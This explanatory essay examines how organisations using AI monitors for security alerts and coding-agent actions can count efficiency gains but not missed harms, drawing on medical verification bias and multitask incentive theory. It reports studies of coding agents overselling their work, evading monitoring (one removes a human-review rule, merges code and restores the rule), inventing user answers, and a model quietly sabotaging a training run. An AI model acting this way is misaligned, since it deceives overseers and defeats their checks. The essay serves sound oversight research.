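# How Measurable Efficiency Gains Crowd Out Unmeasured Safety When Organisations Adopt AI Monitors

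## What does an AI monitor do, and which of its results can be counted?

An AI monitor is an automated system, usually a large language model with instructions and some tools, that reviews events and flags some of them as harmful or suspicious. An event may be a login, a network connection, or a command that a piece of software is about to run. Organisations use monitors when their systems produce far more activity than staff could read and nearly all of it is harmless. The monitor picks out the few events that a person should review or that should be blocked automatically, and lets the rest through.

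### Security alerts and AI agents

One team that uses monitors for this work is the security operations centre (SOC), which watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Detection rules scan the organisation's logs and raise an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern. An analyst then triages the alert, either closing it as harmless or escalating it for deeper investigation. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI triage, describes many centres as receiving tens of thousands of alerts a day, only a small fraction of which point to genuine threats. In AI triage, a language model makes this first decision, often after searching the logs for more evidence. Elastic, a software company, runs three such agents in its own SOC, and its analysts now clear most alerts with a single click in a chat window.

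Monitors also watch other AI systems. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to carry out a task by running commands, editing files and sending data over a network. It can also delete the wrong files or send a password to an outside server. A monitor can deal with such actions at two moments.

An AI monitor can block an agent's actions before they run. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent at OpenAI that approves or denies certain actions of the coding agent Codex, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar check for its own coding agent. A monitor can instead read the record of an agent's actions afterwards, which GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* calls offline monitoring. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding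 agents for risky conduct* that, in March 2026, OpenAI's system for its internal coding agents reviewed sessions after they ended.

The consequences of each kind of error depend on when the check happens. A gate can prevent harm, but every false alarm interrupts someone's work. Review afterwards interrupts only the reviewer, but the harm may already be complete, so limiting it depends heavily on the detection lag, the time between a harmful event and its discovery. Alert triage in a SOC is also review afterwards, because the suspicious login has already happened when a rule raises the alert.

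### The path of an event

Between an event and any response to it lie several stages, and a harmful event can drop out at each of them.

The first quantity is coverage, the share of activity that reaches the monitor. In a SOC, an attack that matches no detection rule raises no alert, so the triage model never receives it. Codex limits coverage deliberately. The agent works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit within one designated area and run local commands. Only requests to act outside the sandbox go to the reviewer. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues count 9,280 that stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer received the other 720, a coverage of 7.2%. The sandbox limits the damage that unreviewed actions can do, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions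 could still do harm inside it.

The monitor then gives each event a suspicion score and compares it with a threshold. Events that score above the threshold become flagged events, which are blocked or reviewed, and the rest become cleared events. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful events but also raises more false alarms. Some monitors return only a yes or a no. Their threshold depends on how their instructions are worded, so a model told to block when in doubt has a low threshold.

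A flag often passes through several more stages before a person reads it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Such filters spare people from reading thousands of flags, but GovAI points out that a later filter can discard a transcript that the monitor had rightly flagged. The human reviewer may also mistake a harmful case for a harmless one. GovAI therefore asks companies to publish separate figures for the share of outputs they monitor, the share of test attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time lag.

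The figure that matters in the end is end-to-end recall, the share of harmful events that pass every filter, reach a human or a block, and lead to action. It is a product:

end-to-end recall = share covered × share of those flagged × share of those that survive later filters × share of those acted on

Each factor here covers only harmful events. If each of the four stages keeps 90% of the harmful events it receives, the whole path keeps 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. A monitor can therefore score well on its own even when the whole system's result is mediocre.

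### Four outcomes and a worked example

Every event is either harmful or harmless, and the system either flags it or clears it, which gives four outcomes. Suppose an organisation has 100,000 events in a week, of which 20 are harmful. Its monitor catches 15 of the 20 and raises 500 false alarms. For simplicity, assume the monitor receives every event and reviewers recognise every harmful event among the flags, so recall and end-to-end recall are the same.

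| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 15 caught | 5 missed | 20 |
| Harmless | 500 false alarms | 99,480 correctly cleared | 99,980 |
| Total | 515 | 99,485 | 100,000 |

A miss is also known as a false negative and a false alarm as a false positive. Five ratios describe the table:

| Ratio | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | harmful events ÷ all events | 20 ÷ 100,000 = 0.02% |
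| Recall | caught ÷ (caught + missed) | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% |
| False-negative rate | missed ÷ (caught + missed) | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% |
| False-positive rate | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correctly cleared) | 500 ÷ 99,980 = 0.5% |
| Precision | caught ÷ (caught + false alarms) | 15 ÷ 515 = 2.9% |

It may seem odd that a monitor which wrongly flags only one harmless event in 200 should be wrong in 97% of its flags. The cause is the base rate. Precision depends on recall, on the false-positive rate and on how common harm is:

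precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If 2% of events were harmful instead of 0.02%, a monitor with the same recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of about 75%. Its precision would be higher only because a larger share of events were harmful.

A precision of 2.9% is within the range that security teams report. *CORTEX* cites research in which "false-positive rates" approach 99%, and industry reports that put the figure at 40–45%. These figures are the share of alerts that are false, which is one minus precision. The false-positive rate in the table above is instead the share of all harmless events that the monitor flags, and confusing the two can make a monitor look two hundred times worse than it is.

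Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of a monitor when harm is rare. The monitor in the example is right 99.5% of the time. A monitor that cleared everything would be right 99.98% of the time but would catch nothing. Elastic writes that the correctness of its AI verdicts rose from 60% to 92%. That is a large improvement, but the figure alone doesn't show how the remaining 8% divides between false alarms and missed attacks.

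### What the organisation can count

By the end of the week, reviewers in the example have sorted the team's 515 flags into 15 real cases and 500 false ones, so the team knows the monitor's precision. It also knows the false-positive rate almost exactly, because nearly all events are harmless and a few unknown misses barely change the denominator. It does not know the recall, the false-negative rate or the base rate, because all three depend on the 5 misses among the 99,485 cleared events, about one in 20,000. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI triage, notes that a closed alert may receive no further review.

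The organisation also has, from the first day, a set of efficiency measures: figures for speed, volume or cost.

| Efficiency measure | How a miss enters it |
|---|---|
| Time to detect | It does not: a missed attack has no detection time to put into the average |
| Time to resolve an alert | As an alert that the team resolved, often quickly |
| Alerts closed per analyst | As one more closed alert |
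| Share of alerts closed automatically | As one more automatic closure |
| Prompts avoided (approvals a person no longer has to give) | As one more prompt avoided |
| Cost in computing, waiting time and staff hours | As the cost of an ordinary cleared event |

In every row, a miss looks the same as a harmless event that the monitor rightly cleared. For example, three weeks might each have 15 harmful events caught, 500 false alarms and 99,485 events cleared. If the cleared events include no harmful ones in the first week, 5 in the second and 50 in the third, recall is 100%, 75% and 23%. Precision and the efficiency measures are identical in all three weeks. The team cannot tell the weeks apart unless someone finds a missed attack by another route, which may happen months later. That long delay then counts towards the time to detect.

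Raising the threshold can improve the measured results while the monitor misses more harmful events. Suppose the monitor now catches 10 of the 20 harmful events instead of 15, and raises 250 false alarms instead of 500. Flags fall from 515 to 260. At ten minutes a flag, review takes 43 hours instead of 86. Precision rises from 2.9% to 3.8%. Every measure on the list has held steady or improved, but the monitor now misses half of all harmful events instead of a quarter. The team can see that confirmed cases fell from 15 to 10, but can't tell from that alone whether the monitor missed more harmful events or fewer occurred.

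Tsegai and colleagues recorded a real instance of this pattern. They gave AI triage systems 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, of which 225 came from an attack, and measured the share of alerts that each system sent on to analysts. The system that sent on the fewest, 8.5%, ran several independent investigations of each alert and took the majority verdict. It dismissed 54.2% of the attack alerts. The researchers' own system sent on 18.4% of all alerts and dismissed 3.1% of the attack alerts. A manager who looked only at analyst workload would have preferred the system that missed more than half of the attack alerts. Since 18% of the alerts came from the attack, no system could have sent on fewer than 18% without missing some. Tsegai and colleagues add that a system that dismissed every alert would create no work for analysts and miss every attack. The comparison used GPT-4.1, a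 model from April 2025, so the miss rates are dated, but the relation between workload and misses does not depend on the model.

The researchers could identify the misses in the experiment because they knew beforehand which alerts came from the attack. An organisation monitoring its own traffic doesn't have that information. Trębacz and colleagues dealt with this by measuring usability on real traffic and safety on synthetic cases. They calculated from real traffic that Auto-review approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, and that Codex sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval. In their snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 potential interruptions became 3. They used synthetic cases for safety because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test on, and found that the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped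 its instructions. Their routine tracking in production covers approval and rejection rates, added delay, user overrides and similar signs of friction, and they also use attack exercises to look for what the reviewer misses. In the snapshot, 9,993 of the 10,000 actions ran as the agent had proposed, but there is no count of how many of those were harmful.

### The crowding-out claim

Crowding out is the shift of effort, budget or settings from an unmeasured aim to a measured one. For AI monitors, the claim is that an organisation that can count its savings but not the harmful events its monitors miss will choose faster and cheaper arrangements, and will therefore catch fewer harmful events than it would have chosen to catch if it could count both.

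Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, has made much the same argument about human analysts. Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* reports his view that analysts measured on how fast they close tickets come under pressure to dismiss alerts as false positives instead of investigating them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*, he thinks such measures persist because organisations gravitate to whatever they can easily express as a number to people outside security. Chismon would judge a SOC by how long it takes to detect and respond to attacks, but he concedes that real attacks should be too rare to give much data, so he recommends simulating them. He is an experienced official reasoning from incentives, and he predicts crowding out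 here without measuring it.

The worked example shows that misses are hard to measure for any monitor that clears most of what it receives. This is a weaker claim than saying that efficiency gains crowd out safety, which also depends on how organisations behave. A team that knows it cannot see its misses might set a low threshold and accept the false alarms, pay people to check a sample of cleared events, or use the hours that the monitor saves to hunt for attacks. To support the stronger claim, the evidence has to show that efficiency figures influenced a decision about a monitor, that the decision lowered recall, and that the organisation would have decided differently if it had been able to see the misses.

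What the monitor replaced also matters. Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant approval prompts are dangerous because users respond by switching off the restrictions, writing rules that allow whole classes of commands, or approving requests they do not understand. If they are right, a monitor that removes most of the prompts could improve efficiency and also catch more harmful actions than the tired people who used to answer those prompts, even if its recall is well below 100%.

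## Why do false alarms get counted while misses do not?

When a monitor raises a false alarm, a reviewer investigates, finds that the event was harmless, and records a false alarm. A missed attack is among the events the monitor cleared, which nobody reviews. Checking only flagged events is called selective verification, and it is the main reason organisations have figures for false alarms but not for misses.

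Reviewing only flagged events is easy to defend because it takes far less time. At ten minutes an event, the 515 flags in the weekly example take 86 hours to review. Reviewing the 99,485 cleared events as well would take about 16,600 more hours, a full working week for more than 400 people, and reviewers would find five misses.

A team can also put a dollar figure on its false alarms, but not on misses it hasn't found. *How do information security workers use host data?* (2018) summarises interviews with security analysts. Most participants agreed that false negatives were important to consider, but one participant's formula for judging a tool was to add up the dollar value of the staff time spent on its false positives.

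### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem with diagnostic tests. To learn how accurate a test is, they compare its results with a reference standard, a more reliable way of telling who has the disease. Often only some patients get the reference standard, and those who test positive are more likely to get it. Begg and Greenes (1983) called the resulting error "verification bias".

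The PSA blood test for prostate cancer is a typical case. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* points out that this leaves little information on whether men below the threshold have cancer.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* states that a study that checks only positive results will overestimate sensitivity (the medical name for recall) and underestimate specificity (one minus the false-positive rate). In the weekly example, the monitor had flagged all 515 reviewed events, of which 15 were harmful and 500 were harmless, so recall and the false-positive rate both appear to be 100%. The team will see at once that the false-positive rate is absurd, and can correct it by assuming that every cleared event was harmless, which gives the right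 answer of 0.5%. But the same assumption sets the number of misses to zero and leaves recall at 100%.

This bias does not always affect precision. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that predictive values, including precision, stay unbiased if the decision to check a patient depends only on the test result. If doctors also use other information to choose whom to check, the predictive values can be biased too. The same would apply if a security team reviewed only the flags that looked interesting.

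A negative result can also be harder to check than a positive one. If a scan for spreading cancer shows a bright spot, a doctor can take a sample from it, but if the scan shows nothing, there is no obvious place to sample, a problem de Groot and colleagues sum up as "where to biopsy?" Similarly, a reviewer can start with the login or command that was flagged, but has no place to start in a week of cleared logs.

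The bias can be large. HealthDay's *Many Prostate Cancers Missed* describes a 2003 study, led by Rinaa Punglia of Harvard Medical School, of 6,691 men who had PSA screening, only 705 of whom had a biopsy. After a statistical correction, the researchers estimated that a threshold of 4.1 would miss 82% of cancers in younger men and 65% in older men. They said earlier studies had overestimated the test's accuracy because doctors do not routinely confirm a healthy reading (PBS, 2003).

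Those figures come from a model, but one large trial checked negative results directly by offering every participant a biopsy after seven years. *Getting It Right* reports that, of the men in the placebo group found to have cancer, more than half had had normal test results throughout. Some prostate cancers never progress, so how much harm these misses did is debatable. If the trial had offered biopsies only to men with abnormal results, no one would have known how many cancers the tests missed.

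Researchers often overlook verification bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major journals.

### Four places where a miss can arise

A harmful event can escape at four points on its path through a monitoring system, and it leaves a different record at each.

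| Where the event escapes | What record remains | How it enters the team's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Outside coverage | Raw logs at most, with no score or verdict | It does not |
| Below the threshold | A score and a verdict of harmless, if the system stores them | As a cleared event |
| At a later filter | The original flag and the decision to drop it | As a false alarm that staff did not have to read |
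| At human review | A closed ticket, usually with a name, a time and a reason | As a confirmed false alarm |

Events outside the monitor's coverage are the hardest to recover. The monitor has no list of them, so they can be checked only in the raw logs, if the team kept any. Events that scored below the threshold are listed, but a miss looks the same in that list as tens of thousands of harmless events.

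Flags that a later filter discarded form a much smaller group, and the monitor has already marked each one as suspicious. Teams could recheck a few hundred of these discards, but they have little reason to, because the filter is meant to remove false alarms and every discard looks like a success.

Misses distort the figures most when a reviewer wrongly dismisses a harmful event that the monitor flagged, because the team records the miss as a false alarm. Suppose reviewers in the weekly example wrongly dismiss 3 of the 15 harmful events among the flags. The team then records 12 catches and 503 false alarms. Measured precision drops from 2.9% to 2.3%, so the monitor looks noisier than it is and the case for raising its threshold looks stronger. If the team also retrains the monitor on reviewers' verdicts, the monitor will learn to clear similar events.

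### What tuning on flagged events does to recall

Teams adjust monitors using the labels they have, nearly all of which are for flagged events. Suppose the monitor in the weekly example separates harmful from harmless events fairly well, and the team raises the threshold until false alarms fall from 500 to 100. The monitor now also misses 4 of the 15 harmful events it used to catch.

| | Before | After | Can the team see it? |
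|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 500 | 100 | Yes |
| Harmful events caught | 15 | 11 | Yes |
| Flags to review | 515 | 111 | Yes |
| Review time | 86 hours | 18.5 hours | Yes |
| Precision | 2.9% | 9.9% | Yes |
| Harmful events missed | 5 | 9 | No |
| Recall | 75% | 55% | No |

Flags fall by 78% and precision more than triples. Catches also fall, from 15 to 11 a week, but that drop is easy to dismiss as chance. If harmful events occur independently, a weekly count that averages 15 will typically vary by about four (the square root of 15). The team would need roughly seven weeks of data from each side of the change before the drop clearly stood out from chance. Even then, catches might have fallen only because there were fewer attacks.

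A careful team can learn more before it raises the threshold. It can check the scores of last week's 515 reviewed flags and find that 4 of the 15 catches would fall below the new threshold. The team would then know it was giving up about a quarter of its catches, but not that recall was falling from 75% to 55%. After the change, nobody reviews events that score between the old and new thresholds, so later data will contain no labels for them.

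The team can also use the labels to count how many false alarms a higher threshold would prevent, but not how many misses a lower threshold would catch, because nobody has reviewed the events below the current one. To estimate those misses, the team would have to review some of those events and accept the extra work.

Security teams also reduce false alarms by adding exclusions to their detection rules. An exclusion stops a rule from raising an alert in a stated circumstance, such as when a known backup program reads the disk. The rule then also misses any attack that fits the exclusion. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions lasted at least three years.

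Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U suggest that exclusions persist because alerts are what usually prompt people to review a rule, and an exclusion stops those alerts. Maintainers were no quicker to remove an exclusion when the rule was the only one in the collection covering a particular attack technique, although there were only 71 such exclusions. The study counts edits to rules, not missed attacks, and a sensible exclusion would also stay in place for years. Still, maintainers narrowed these rules far more often than they reversed the narrowing.

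Tuning does not always reduce recall much. In *STRAL*, Ndichu, Ozawa and colleagues (2026) used datasets in which every alert already had a label, so they could see each detection that an update lost. They compared a fixed alert screener with versions that kept retraining on newly labelled alerts. On one dataset, a version that tested each update against past labels cut false positives from 522 to 471 and lost two of the fixed screener's detections. On two much smaller datasets, retraining removed a few false positives and lost no detections.

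On the fourth dataset, the retrained screener missed 40.1% of the important alerts that the fixed screener had caught, but recall still rose from 36.1% to 40.3% because it made 3,000 new detections. False positives rose by 151%. A team with labels only for its flagged alerts could not tell how many detections an update had lost.

### The same pattern in a study of coding agents

Researchers who study monitors can also end up checking mainly what the monitors flag. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by the AI research organisation Transluce, used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. Some came from the public dataset SWE-chat, and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

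The judge looked for overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when it leads the user to believe that its work is more complete or better tested than the record supports. It evades monitoring when it weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission, for example by disabling tests or skipping a required review. The judge called a case severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching production.

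| | SWE-chat: severe | SWE-chat: all cases | Transluce: severe | Transluce: all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Overselling | 1.8% | 34.7% | 0.1% | 5.7% |

The severe rates of about 2% therefore apply only to the public sessions, which came from developers who opted in to public logging. *SWE-chat* (2026) describes these developers as early adopters who may not represent other users. One person's sessions account for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that person's projects had explicit review rules for an agent to break.

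Transluce refined the judge over several rounds. Claude Fable, a language model, drafted a set of instructions for each behaviour, and the researchers rewrote them by hand where needed. They ran the judge on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the cases it rated severe, and revised the instructions. They also compared its results with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued as strongly as it could that each severe verdict was wrong and decided whether to overturn it. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

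Most of these checks could only remove false positives. Transluce says it particularly aimed to avoid false positives in severe cases, which is reasonable for a study that accuses agents of misconduct. The judge's instructions also reduce false positives by requiring a verdict of "not severe" when the transcript leaves the matter unclear. The hand-labelled set could have exposed bad sessions that the judge had passed, but Transluce does not report how large the set was or what share of its bad sessions the judge caught. Readers therefore cannot estimate from the study how many severe cases it missed.

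Even a low miss rate could change the result, because the judge cleared so many sessions. A rate of 1.9% means about 95 severe evasion cases among 4,990 sessions. If the judge had wrongly cleared 1% of the other 4,895, the true rate would be 2.9%. Transluce also found that some misconduct is hard to detect. For example, the judge has to check the entire transcript to notice that an agent never launched a required review.

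*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a check for misses as well as one for false alarms. The study used a language model to find disagreements between developers and coding agents in 20,574 sessions. A second pass, meant to remove false positives, discarded 46% of the 29,896 episodes found in the first. To check for misses, two annotators rated how completely the system had covered a small sample of 30 sessions, and gave it an average of 1.77 out of 2.

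### Delay and rarity

A reviewer can label a false alarm within minutes but may not learn of a miss for months. Analysts in the 2018 interviews described finding old misses by running new detectors on historical data. That works only if the organisation has kept the data and since learned what to look for.

Suppose one in ten misses in the weekly example is eventually discovered, each after six months. Three months after adopting the monitor, the team would have 6,500 labelled false alarms and would have discovered none of the 65 misses that had occurred. It might already have changed the threshold on that evidence. By the time the first misses are discovered, the team may also have replaced the model, and people can then dismiss the findings as a problem with the old one.

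Misses are so rare that anyone is unlikely to find one by chance. A person who read 1,000 randomly chosen cleared events would have a 95% chance of finding none of the five misses, and might wrongly conclude that the monitor was catching everything. Rarity also leaves researchers with few real cases to test on. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote that the lack of public datasets of labelled incidents limited its ability to measure its monitors' accuracy. It released 10,919 labelled agent transcripts to help fill the gap.

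### Misses that come to light without review

Some misses come to light without a reviewer. If a monitor approves a command that deletes a company's main database, the service stops working and customers complain. Ransomware locks people out of their files and displays a demand for money. When misses interrupt something people depend on, an organisation can count many of them from outages, complaints and outside reports, though it still has to trace each incident back to the event the monitor cleared.

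Users of coding agents also catch many failures themselves. Tang and colleagues found 16,118 well-supported episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. In one session that Transluce describes, an agent invented the user's answers to sixteen planning questions and recorded them as the user's decisions. The user, who had never seen the questions, noticed.

Complaints are a poor measure of failures when the user has no reason to be suspicious. Tang and colleagues counted only failures that drew a visible objection, so they missed those that developers silently fixed or never noticed. In 22.6% of the episodes they counted, the agent had misreported its own work, and a developer who believes such a report will not complain. In another of Transluce's cases, an agent removed the rule that required a human to review its code, merged the code, and then restored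 the rule, so anyone who checked the settings afterwards would have found them in order.

Other harms are hard to notice. Copied data is still in its place, and a stolen password still works for its owner. A security flaw in a program may have no visible effect until someone exploits it. Sabotaged research can produce results that look normal. In an experiment that Anthropic describes, Gemini 3.1 Pro substituted zeros for the numbers a training run was supposed to use and let the run appear successful. It disclosed the change only when the researchers asked directly.

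When harms are quiet, treating a lack of complaints as proof that cleared events were harmless repeats another error from medicine. de Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple test for elbow fractures. Patients with a positive result were due to have an X-ray, while those with a negative result got a telephone call about a week later. The study's researchers treated the two checks as equally reliable. However, 181 patients with a negative result had an X-ray anyway. Using their results, de Groot and colleagues estimated that the share of correct negative results was below the 97% needed to rule out a fracture safely.

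An organisation that relies on complaints will therefore learn mostly about disruptive harms. A year without outages is fair evidence that its monitor rarely approves destructive commands, but very weak evidence that nobody has stolen data.

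## Why would an organisation favour the gain it can measure?

A security team may still work hard to prevent misses it cannot count, depending partly on what the organisation rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied the general problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, where they worked out how an employer should pay a worker who has several duties when the employer can measure only some of them.

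Holmström and Milgrom introduce the problem with a dispute about schools. Supporters of performance pay wanted to reward teachers for their students' test scores, expecting the teachers to work harder. Opponents replied that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. They thought a fixed salary would be better than a bonus based only on what tests can measure.

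### The multitask model

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker finds effort burdensome and decides how much to put into each task. The employer cannot see this effort, only imperfect measures of some of its results, and pays a fixed wage plus a commission based on those measures. The commission motivates work, but when the worker has several tasks, it also draws attention towards the ones that earn it.

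How much this matters depends on how the tasks interact. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, for example because both compete for the same hours, and complements if it makes effort on the other easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people do some work without a bonus. A teacher, for example, may want to teach children to think even without extra pay.

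A small version of the model applies this to a security team. The team divides its effort between throughput, t1, which includes closing alerts quickly and cutting false alarms, and detection, t2, which includes investigating doubtful alerts and hunting for missed attacks. The organisation rewards throughput at a rate b, through bonuses, promotions or simply approval. Detection earns no reward, but the team values it at a rate m out of professional pride. The cost of effort is:

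cost = (t1² + t2²)/2 + k·t1·t2

The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, describes the interaction. It is positive if the tasks are substitutes, negative if they are complements, and zero if they do not affect each other. The team chooses t1 and t2 to make this total as large as possible:

b·t1 + m·t2 − (t1² + t2²)/2 − k·t1·t2

At the best choice, a little more effort on either task brings in exactly what it costs, which gives two conditions:

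b = t1 + k·t2

m = t2 + k·t1

Replacing t1 in the second condition with b − k·t2 gives the detection effort:

t2 = (m − kb)/(1 − k²)

In the same way, t1 = (b − km)/(1 − k²). Both formulas hold as long as neither effort comes out negative. With m = 1, they give these results:

| Reward for throughput (b) | Throughput effort, k = 0.5 | Detection effort, k = 0.5 | Detection effort, k = 0 | Detection effort, k = −0.5 |
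|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.67 |

An effort of zero means the team does only the minimum its job requires. When k is 0.5, raising the reward for throughput from 0.5 to 2 reduces detection effort from 1 to zero. The team still cares about detection as much as before, since m has not changed, but it now does so much rewarded work that the burden of any extra detection work would outweigh the satisfaction.

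### When a weak reward is best

The organisation cannot solve this by paying for detection, because it has no measure of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the only way left to encourage the unmeasured task through pay is to reward the measured one less. If the organisation can measure throughput without error, their formula for the best reward becomes, in the small version:

best b = B1 − k·B2

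Here B1 is what a unit of throughput effort is worth to the organisation, and B2 is what a unit of detection effort is worth. The best reward is the one that gives the organisation and the team the largest combined benefit after subtracting the cost of effort. If B1 and B2 are both 2 and k is 0.5, the best reward is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, half of what a unit of throughput effort is worth. An organisation that left detection out of the calculation would set the reward at 2 and get no detection effort.

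In an extreme case, it is best to pay no bonus at all for the result that can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom noticed that home-remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do. They argue that a commercial buyer can specify and check quality, while a homeowner cannot easily measure care or helpful advice. They assume that the contractor can shift attention freely between speed and care, and that a job done with no care is worthless. Any bonus for speed would then draw all the contractor's attention to speed, so a fixed fee is best.

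This result alone does not predict crowding out. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages. In their model, employers know what the unmeasured task is worth and weaken the rewards for measured tasks to protect it. A well-run security team might do the same by not judging analysts on ticket times. For crowding out to occur, the organisation must also set the reward for throughput too high. Managers could do this because they underestimate the harm from misses they never see, or because their own superiors judge them on throughput.

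Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easiest to measure to one person and the hardest to another. The employer can then reward measurable work strongly without drawing anyone away from the rest. They admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks. An analyst who closes an alert decides both how fast and how carefully to do it, so speed and care cannot be assigned to different people. However, searching old logs for missed attacks can be a separate job.

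### When rewarding throughput improves detection

If k is negative, the same equations give the opposite result. In the last column of the table, raising the reward for throughput from 0.5 to 2 increases detection effort from 1.67 to 2.67. The best reward is also higher, at 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 if both kinds of effort are again worth 2. This is more than throughput itself is worth, because the reward also improves detection.

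This could happen in a security team if false alarms wear analysts out. An analyst who no longer has to close hundreds of them has more attention for the real alerts. Trębacz and colleagues similarly argue that people who see fewer approval prompts may read each one more carefully. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for complements in their general formula, but they acknowledge that the simpler model behind most of their results excludes them because it treats all tasks as competing for the same attention.

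The sign of k probably depends on how the team increases throughput. Fixing a rule that raises an alert for every nightly backup frees attention and may lose very little. Telling analysts to close each alert within two minutes takes attention away from the hard cases. Raising a monitor's threshold frees attention but directly loses some catches, as happened when false alarms in the weekly example fell from 500 to 100. The sign could also change over time, because a team may start with many alerts it can safely remove and later be left with alerts that all need thought.

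Whether throughput helps or harms detection is therefore an empirical question. If detection held steady or improved when a monitor reduced workload, throughput and detection were probably not competing much.

### What happens when employers pay for quantity

The best test of the model comes from Chinese factories, where researchers measured the quality that managers did not. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, ran nine experimental sessions at five firms in Fujian province, with 126 workers who did not know they were in an experiment. Their jobs were simple, such as packing alarm devices and fitting parts into clock modules. Managers recorded each worker's output, but they inspected at most 5% of the products and did not record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every item and traced each defect to a worker.

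After a baseline period, each worker spent one round with a bonus and one without, in random order. The bonus paid a fixed sum for every unit above an hourly target, which was on average 24% above normal output. The bonus added about 40% to base pay. In the round without a bonus, workers received only a letter encouraging them to work hard.

| Effect of the bonus, compared with the letter alone | Output | Defect rate |
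|---|---|---|
| All workers | +16.2% | +72.4% |
| Workers on a flat hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Workers already paid by the piece | +3.7% | No significant change |

Workers therefore produced more and made more mistakes, as the model predicts for substitutes. The letter alone raised output by about 9% over the baseline without a significant rise in the defect rate. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that workers could work somewhat faster without loss of quality, and that the money led them to take less care.

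The large percentages in the table describe a small number of defects. On average, workers made 1.2% of all possible mistakes in the letter round and 1.6% in the bonus round. These raw averages mix very different jobs, while the table's percentages compare each worker with himself or herself. The extra output more than made up for the defects, so a firm that lost only the value of each faulty clock would still have gained. A security team cannot assume the same, because one missed attack may cost more than the team saves by closing thousands of alerts quickly.

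The trade-off appeared only among workers on a flat wage. Hong and colleagues suggest that piece-rate workers, who already earned more for each extra unit, were working close to their limit before the bonus began. The researchers did not assign the wage systems at random, and the jobs differed between factories, so other explanations are possible. Salaried security analysts with a new throughput target are probably more like the flat-wage workers.

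Other studies found smaller effects or none, often in workplaces where someone could observe quality. Hossain and List ran a similar experiment in one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could see the quality of the work, and found that quality did not fall. Lazear studied windshield installers who were paid by the piece but had to redo faulty work at their own expense. In experiments in Kenya and India, performance pay for teachers raised results on the rewarded measures without lowering results on the others.

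Hong and colleagues cite a study by Chetty, Saez and Sandor that shows how being observed affects different parts of the same job. An economics journal paid its referees to submit reports on time, and they became much faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their reports to the authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter.

Hong and colleagues conclude that an employer who cannot pay for every part of a job should at least try to observe the unpaid parts, and perhaps publish the results. A security team would find this harder than a clock factory would, because misses are so rare among cleared events. The experiments show that people can take less care when rewarded for quantity. But each lasted only about three days and used large cash bonuses, so they don't show how strongly an analyst would respond to a chart of average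 closing times.

### Why prevention earns no credit

Managers may overvalue throughput even when they want both speed and safety. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, studied why companies often abandon useful improvement programmes. Over a decade, they did more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, chemicals and semiconductors, and built computer models of what they saw.

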